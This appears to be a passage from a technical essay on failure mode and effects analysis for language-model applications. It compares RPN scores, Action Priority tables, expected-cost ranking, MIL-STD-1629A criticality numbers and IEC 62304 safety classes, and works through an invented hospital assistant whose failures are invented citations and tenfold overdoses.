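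For example, suppose one failure has an S of 10 and a rate of 3.9 per million, another has an S of 9 and a rate of 4.1 per million, and both have a D of 10. With logarithmic severity steps, the expected loss from the first is almost four times as large. But on the ten-row table, the first has an O of 1 and a low priority, while the second has an O of 2 and a high priority.

The rule makes sense if an O of 1 means that a preventive control has eliminated the failure, as in AIAG's 2008 criteria. It doesn't if a 1 means "up to 4 per million", because a service as large as ChatGPT could then have tens of thousands of grave, undetected failures a week rated as low priority. A team that combines measured rates with the AP table should therefore enter an O of at least 2 for a severe failure, however low the count.

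AP corrects the example of the three legal research failures. With a D of 6, the wrong citation format and the revealed secrets both have a medium priority, and the omitted exception has a low one. But AP does not approximate expected loss. A failure with an S of 9, an O of 6 and a D of 1 has an RPN of 54 and a high priority, while one with an S of 6, an O of 7 and a D of 10 has an RPN of 420 and only a medium priority. If all three scales were logarithmic, with each step a factor of four, the second failure's expected loss would be about 16,000 times the first's.

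Barsalou compared AP with the RPN on 10,000 simulated combinations of ratings. Of these, 3,199 had a high AP and 5,141 had an RPN of 100 or more. A company that acted only on high priorities would therefore take fewer actions than one that used an RPN cut-off of 100. If it also acted on medium priorities, the number would be about the same. A team using the RPN cut-off would ignore 249 of the high-priority combinations. The simulation used each rating from 1 to 10 equally often, which real worksheets do not, so these proportions will differ in practice.

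Copies of the table also differ in one place. For an S of 7 or 8, an O of 6 or 7 and a D of 1, Relyence lists a medium priority and Barsalou lists a high one. A team should check its copy against the handbook.

### An AI developer's score from 1 to 64

AI developers multiply ratings too. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the documents in which 12 companies explain how they manage severe risks from advanced AI. One company scores each hazard from 1 to 64, and Stelling and colleagues find it unclear how it arrives at the component scores. The company is the chipmaker Nvidia, and the formula comes from Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*:

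Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency has four levels, from 1 for "very low probability" to 4 for "high probability". The other four components are each scored 0.5, 1 or 2. For example, a transient effect scores 0.5 for duration and a permanent one scores 2. Each bracket therefore ranges from 1 to 4, and the highest score is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

The frequency levels have no rates attached. If they divided six orders of magnitude equally, each level would cover a factor of about 32. A control that moved a hazard from "high" to "medium" would then cut its frequency about 32-fold but its score by only 25%. Making a latent, random fault easy to detect would lower the second bracket from 4 to 2.5 and the score by 37.5%. Better detection would therefore lower the score more than a 32-fold reduction in failures would, even if nobody could act on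 it in time.

The proof about sums and products doesn't fully apply, because the score doesn't measure how much harm a hazard does. Simkin and colleagues call the first bracket severity, but it contains only how long the effect lasts and how fast it begins. A permanent, instantaneous spelling mistake in an archive gets the same 4 as a death. Adding the components instead of multiplying them would not fix this, because the formula would still need a term for the size of the harm.

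The published example also has an error. Simkin and colleagues give disinformation from adversarial prompts a score of 49, which three controls reduce to 5. No combination of levels produces 49, since the only possible scores above 40 are 48 and 64. A score of 5 can come from a frequency level of 1 or 2, so a reader can't tell how often Nvidia expects the hazard to occur after the controls.

Simkin and colleagues argue that comparing risk levels across models and types of risk is far more valuable than knowing the exact size of each risk, which provides little insight because people perceive risks differently. But a product of category numbers is least reliable for such comparisons. The practical damage may be small, because a separate assessment determines who has to approve a model. It uses the highest of three scores, each from 1 to 5, for the model's intended use, capabilities and autonomy,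 instead of multiplying them.

### Scores as the start of a discussion

Defenders of these methods say that a score is only meant to start a discussion. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that risk matrices have many limitations and can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them, but finds them very effective for getting timely results in a facilitated workshop. Vatanpour and colleagues similarly advise using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them. Ciani and colleagues conclude that the ordinary RPN is still suitable in many real cases, since every alternative they compared also has drawbacks.

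This defence works only for failures that the team discusses. An experienced lawyer who sees "reveals another client's secrets" in the worksheet will not care that its RPN is 120 rather than 150. But an FMEA can have hundreds of rows, and teams start with the highest RPNs and stop when they run out of time or money, so they may never discuss the rest. Barsalou reports that some customers require action on every RPN above a threshold, even though experts advise against thresholds. With a threshold of 125, the team would discuss the omitted exception and skip both failures with a higher expected loss.

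Cox rejects even the weaker claim that matrices help screen out less serious problems, because they may screen out the wrong ones when frequency and severity are negatively correlated. A team that must keep the RPN can guard against this by also discussing every row with an O or an S of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. In the legal research example, that rule would return both the wrong citation format and the revealed secrets to the discussion.

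## When should the probability itself replace the rating?

A team that has counted a language model's failures should use the per-query probability (p) in its calculations and keep the occurrence rating (O) for sorting and reporting. Without a count, a rating marked as a judgement is usually the best a team can do.

Engineers have at least three established alternatives to an occurrence rating. They can rank failures by expected cost, calculate the criticality number from a US military standard, or assume that the software will fail and assess only the consequences, as makers of medical software do.

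In an invented example, a hospital's assistant answers 200,000 staff questions about medicines a year. In 1 answer in 50, the advice is sound but the guideline page it cites does not exist. Nobody checks the citations, and half the readers lose $5 worth of time looking for the page. In 1 answer in 100,000, the assistant gives a dose ten times too high. A pharmacist checks every dose but misses one overdose in ten, and a quarter of the missed overdoses kill or seriously harm a patient.

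| Method | Invented page | Tenfold overdose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RPN (S × O × D) | 2 × 8 × 10 = 160 | 10 × 2 × 9 = 180 |
| Expected cost per year | $10,000 | about $100,000 |
| Criticality number | 2,000 minor effects per year | 0.05 catastrophic effects per year |
| Assumed failure | lowest safety class | highest safety class |

O and D come from the ten-row logarithmic table. The two RPNs are nearly equal, although the expected costs differ by a factor of ten.

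### Ranking by expected cost

Brennan (2017), in *Economic Impact Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, a doctoral thesis, traces this method to Gilchrist, who proposed a formula in 1993:

EC = C × n × Pf × Pd

EC is the expected cost, C the cost of one failure, n the number of items, Pf the probability that an item fails and Pd the probability that the failure reaches the customer. For the invented page, n is 200,000, Pf is 0.02 and Pd is 1. C averages $2.50 because only half of the readers lose any time. Multiplying these four values gives an expected cost of $10,000 a year.

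Kmenta and Ishii instead list every failure scenario, meaning every route from a cause to a final effect. They multiply each scenario's probability by its cost and add the results. Detection needs no separate term, because the scenarios include failures that somebody catches. The two overdoses expected each year divide as follows.

| Scenario | Share of overdoses | Times per year | Cost each | Cost per year |
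| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The pharmacist catches it | 0.9 | 1.8 | $50 | $90 |
| It reaches a patient but does no serious harm | 0.075 | 0.15 | $2,000 | $300 |
| It kills or seriously harms a patient | 0.025 | 0.05 | $2,000,000 | $100,000 |

Gilchrist's formula omits the $90 because it counts only failures that reach the customer. The omission hardly matters for an overdose, but it would matter for an AI scribe whose drafts a physician corrects, because most of the cost may be the physician's time.

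The ranking of the overdose above the invented pages is fairly secure. If p for the overdose came from 3 failures in 300,000 test answers, its 95% interval is 2.1 to 29 per million, and the expected cost is between about $21,000 and $293,000. Even the lower figure is twice the expected cost of the invented pages.

Whether to pay for a fix is less certain. Brennan ranks fixes by how much they save after their cost, and marks a fix that loses money "no change". Suppose a program to check doses costs $120,000 a year and prevents nine in ten overdoses. At the estimated p it saves about $90,000 before its cost, so Brennan would mark it "no change". At the upper end of the interval it saves about $264,000 and is worth buying. A hospital that looked only at the point estimate would leave patients exposed to preventable overdoses, even though the true probability could easily be three times as high.

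Anyone who uses Brennan's method should correct its formula for the cost after a fix, which multiplies the remaining failure cost by the price of the extra parts in each unit instead of adding the price of those parts across all units. In Brennan's example, a car maker builds 34,000 fuel systems a year and loses $425,000 a year to clogged pumps. Adding a $5 filter to each system would cut the failure rate from 5% to 1% and the cost per failure from $250 to $200, for a one-time cost of $5,000. The thesis calculates a saving of $80,000 and ranks the filter second among the fixes. With the corrected formula, the saving is $182,000 and the filter ranks first.

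Brennan also compared the method with the RPN on 63 failure modes of an aerospace access cover. Fixing the modes with an RPN of at least 100 saved an estimated $2.9 million, against $4.2 million for the fixes that Brennan's method selected. This is weak evidence for the method, because the rankings were compared by estimated savings, which Brennan's method was built to maximise, and those estimates may contain the same formula error.

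The comparison is more useful as a warning about rare failures. The three modes with the highest RPNs, all failures in operation, dropped out of Brennan's ranking because they were improbable and expensive to fix. The manufacturer had built only 91 covers. For failures that had never occurred, Brennan used an estimator that, with a misprint corrected, gives 0.76% for 91 units without a failure. But the thesis plots it for planned production of 150 units a year, so the estimate falls from 0.46% after one year to 0.05% after ten. This in effect treats covers that had not been built as if they had been tested without a failure. The 91 covers actually built would have given a 95% upper limit of 3.2%.

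### The criticality number

The US military standard *MIL-STD-1629A* (1980) has a formula that needs no prices:

Cm = β × α × λp × t

The result, Cm, is the criticality number for one failure mode. The table gives each factor's meaning and its value for the hospital's assistant, assuming that 1 answer in 40 contains a failure of some kind.

| Factor | Meaning for hardware | Meaning for a language model | Invented page | Overdose |
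| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| λp | Failure rate of the part | Chance of any failure in one answer | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| α | Share of the part's failures that take this form | Share of the model's failures that take this form | 0.8 | 0.0004 |
| β | Chance that this failure has the stated effect | The same | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| t | Operating hours or cycles | Answers per year | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Cm | Expected number of such effects | Expected effects per year | 2,000 | 0.05 |

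Hardware engineers often look up λp in a handbook of part failure rates and then use α to divide it among the failure modes. No such handbook exists for language models, but a team can directly measure α × λp, which is the p for one failure mode.

β is harder to measure, because it depends on what people do with a wrong answer. The standard offers only broad guidance: 1 for an actual loss, 0.1 to 1 for a probable loss, up to 0.1 for a possible loss and 0 for no effect. An analyst who judged serious harm from an overdose "possible" and entered 0.1 would get a criticality number four times as high as the one in the table. The standard recommends using criticality numbers only as "indicators of relative priorities" because they rest on subjective judgements. For a language model with counted failures, most of that subjectivity is in β.

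The formula also assumes a constant failure rate, as ReliaSoft points out, but a language model's rate can change with an update or a new mix of questions.

Each criticality number belongs to one of four severity categories, from minor to catastrophic. DSI's *FMECA Criticality Report* objects that numbers from different categories can't be compared, so they don't produce a single list of the most critical failures. To rank the 2,000 wasted searches against the 0.05 catastrophic overdoses, for example, someone still has to decide how many wasted searches are as bad as one overdose.

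For the most severe failures, though, this separation is an advantage. The hospital can add the criticality numbers of all its catastrophic failure modes, such as overdoses and missed drug interactions, to get the expected number of catastrophes a year. It can then compare that total with a limit without putting a price on a life.

The standard has five probability levels for teams without failure rates, and calls for criticality numbers as data become available. PTC's *Criticality Analysis*, a help page for FMEA software, describes the same division between levels and calculated numbers in current practice. The levels suit language models poorly because they are based on a failure mode's share of all the item's failures. The overdose makes up 0.04% of the assistant's failures, which puts it in the lowest level, "extremely unlikely". If the hospital eliminated the invented pages, the overdose's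 share would rise to 0.2% and its level to "remote", even though overdoses would be as frequent as before.

### Assuming that the software will fail

IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical software, divides software into three safety classes. Class A is for software that cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk of injury, class B for possible minor injury and class C for possible death or serious injury. Higher classes require more rigorous development.

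In the 2006 edition, if a hazard could result from software that did not behave as specified, "the probability of such a malfunction shall be assumed to be 100%". IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) made the classification rules risk-based. According to the Johner Institute, a medical-device consultancy, the amended sentence is "Probability of a software failure shall be assumed to be 1", and it applies only when a manufacturer determines the safety class.

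The 2015 wording is still current. In July 2026, the Johner Institute expected the committee to circulate a second draft of the new edition within weeks and to publish the standard perhaps in 2029. An earlier draft kept the sentence.

The assumption made sense for conventional software. Metal parts fail at random as they wear, so engineers can estimate a rate from a large number of identical parts. A bug is a systematic fault. Every copy of the program has it, and the same inputs under the same conditions trigger it every time. Testing also changes the program, because developers fix the bugs they find. The 2006 edition's stated reason was that there was no consensus on how to determine the probability of software failures with traditional statistics.

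*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites a similar rule in the aviation standard DO-178C, under which developing software to a given level of rigour does not give it a failure rate that engineers can use like a hardware failure rate.

The Johner Institute argues that manufacturers should still estimate realistic probabilities when they assess risk under ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. If every fault were assumed to have a probability of 1, the risk of almost any standalone medical software would be unacceptable. Georg Heidenreich, a member of the German standards committee for medicine who followed the drafting, agrees that this assumption was meant for classification, not for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

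The institute suggests that a manufacturer of well-developed and thoroughly tested new software can assume a failure probability of at most 1 in 100 per use, but it presents no data for that figure. A team with a language model can get a better estimate by counting failures. ISO's *Medical devices* (2020), the guidance on ISO 14971, has a separate section for risks whose probability cannot be estimated, but that section does not apply to a failure that a team has counted 3 times in 300,000 answers.

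The assumption is still useful for designing controls outside the model. The first question in a decision tree in LDRA's *IEC 62304 Technical Briefing* is whether a software failure can create a hazardous situation, and the next is how well controls outside the software reduce the risk. If every answer from the hospital's assistant contained an overdose, the pharmacist would miss 20,000 a year and 5,000 patients would suffer serious harm. The pharmacist's check alone therefore can't justify a lower class, so the overdose stays in class C. The invented page can only waste time, so it is class A.

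That conclusion still holds if a model update makes overdoses a hundred times as common. It also applies to people who deliberately provoke failures, for whom an average p is nearly irrelevant.

For most other decisions, assuming a probability of 1 discards too much information. A model that recommends an overdose once in 100 answers gets the same class as one that does so once in 10 million. A hospital choosing between those two models needs the measured rates.

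### The case for keeping ratings

**Data are sparse.** A team may have to fill in a worksheet months before it has a working assistant to test. Writing "p = 0.00001" at that stage would give a guess a precision it doesn't have, while a rating at least looks approximate. This is a good reason to use ratings early in a project. Once testing starts, even a small test without failures gives an upper limit on the probability. The team needs the same evidence to choose a rating, and a reader learns more from "below 1 in 1,000, from 3,000 answers without a failure" than from a 5.

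Pharmacists, lawyers and software engineers on the same team can all discuss a scale from 1 to 10. Brennan describes a trial at a car parts supplier in which von Ahsen introduced a cost-based FMEA. The staff found its formula, which included several customer reactions and both internal and external costs, too difficult, and they went back to expressing probabilities as ranks. That is a serious objection to complicated cost formulas but not to p itself. A spreadsheet can turn p into "4,000 invented pages and 2 overdoses a year", which a pharmacist will probably understand faster than ratings of 8 and 2.

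**Some harms are hard to price.** Brennan's external costs are the manufacturer's costs from warranties, recalls, complaint investigations, discounts, penalties and lawsuits, so a patient's death counts only for what the manufacturer has to pay. A hospital should not measure severity this way.

But the team can use p in place of O without replacing S with a price, because the criticality number keeps severity as a category. Alternatively, the team can calculate the price at which its ranking would change. The overdose has a higher expected cost than the invented pages if a serious harm costs more than about $190,000, or about $960,000 if p is at the bottom of its interval. The team can agree that a patient's life is worth more than either figure without agreeing on an exact value.

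**Worksheets and audits already use ratings.** A manufacturer may have thousands of old rows, and some of its customers require action above a fixed RPN. Auditors can also be slow to accept a change, and the Johner Institute reports that some still insist on the 100% sentence from 2006. The simplest solution is to keep the O column and calculate it from p.

### One row with both

The overdose row has too many columns to fit across a page, so the table below lists them from top to bottom. The model name and dates are invented, like the rest of the example.

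| Column | Entry | Decisions that should use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure mode | Answer gives a dose ten times too high, from any cause | |
| Exposure unit | One answer; 200,000 answers per year | Converting p into failures per year |
| Probability (p) | 10 per million (3 failures in 300,000 answers) | Comparing fixes or models, together with the interval |
| 95% interval | 2.1 to 29 per million | Deciding whether to release the assistant or test further |
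| Model version and test dates | Assistant 4.2, 2–20 November 2026 | Deciding when to retest |
| Chance that the pharmacist misses it | 10% | Improving the pharmacist's check |
| Chance of serious harm if missed | 25% (judgement) | Estimating harm to patients |
| Expected serious harms | 0.05 per year | Ranking against other catastrophic failures |
| Severity rating (S) | 10 | Choosing controls that must work even if the model fails |
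| Occurrence rating (O) | 2 on the ten-row table; the interval covers 1 to 3 | Sorting a long worksheet; reporting to customers and auditors |

For the release decision, the hospital should use the upper end of the interval. At 29 per million, the assistant would recommend about six overdoses a year and cause 0.15 serious harms a year, or roughly one every seven years. The hospital should set its acceptable limit before seeing the test results. An O of 2 would not help, because it doesn't include the number of answers or the chance that the pharmacist misses an overdose.
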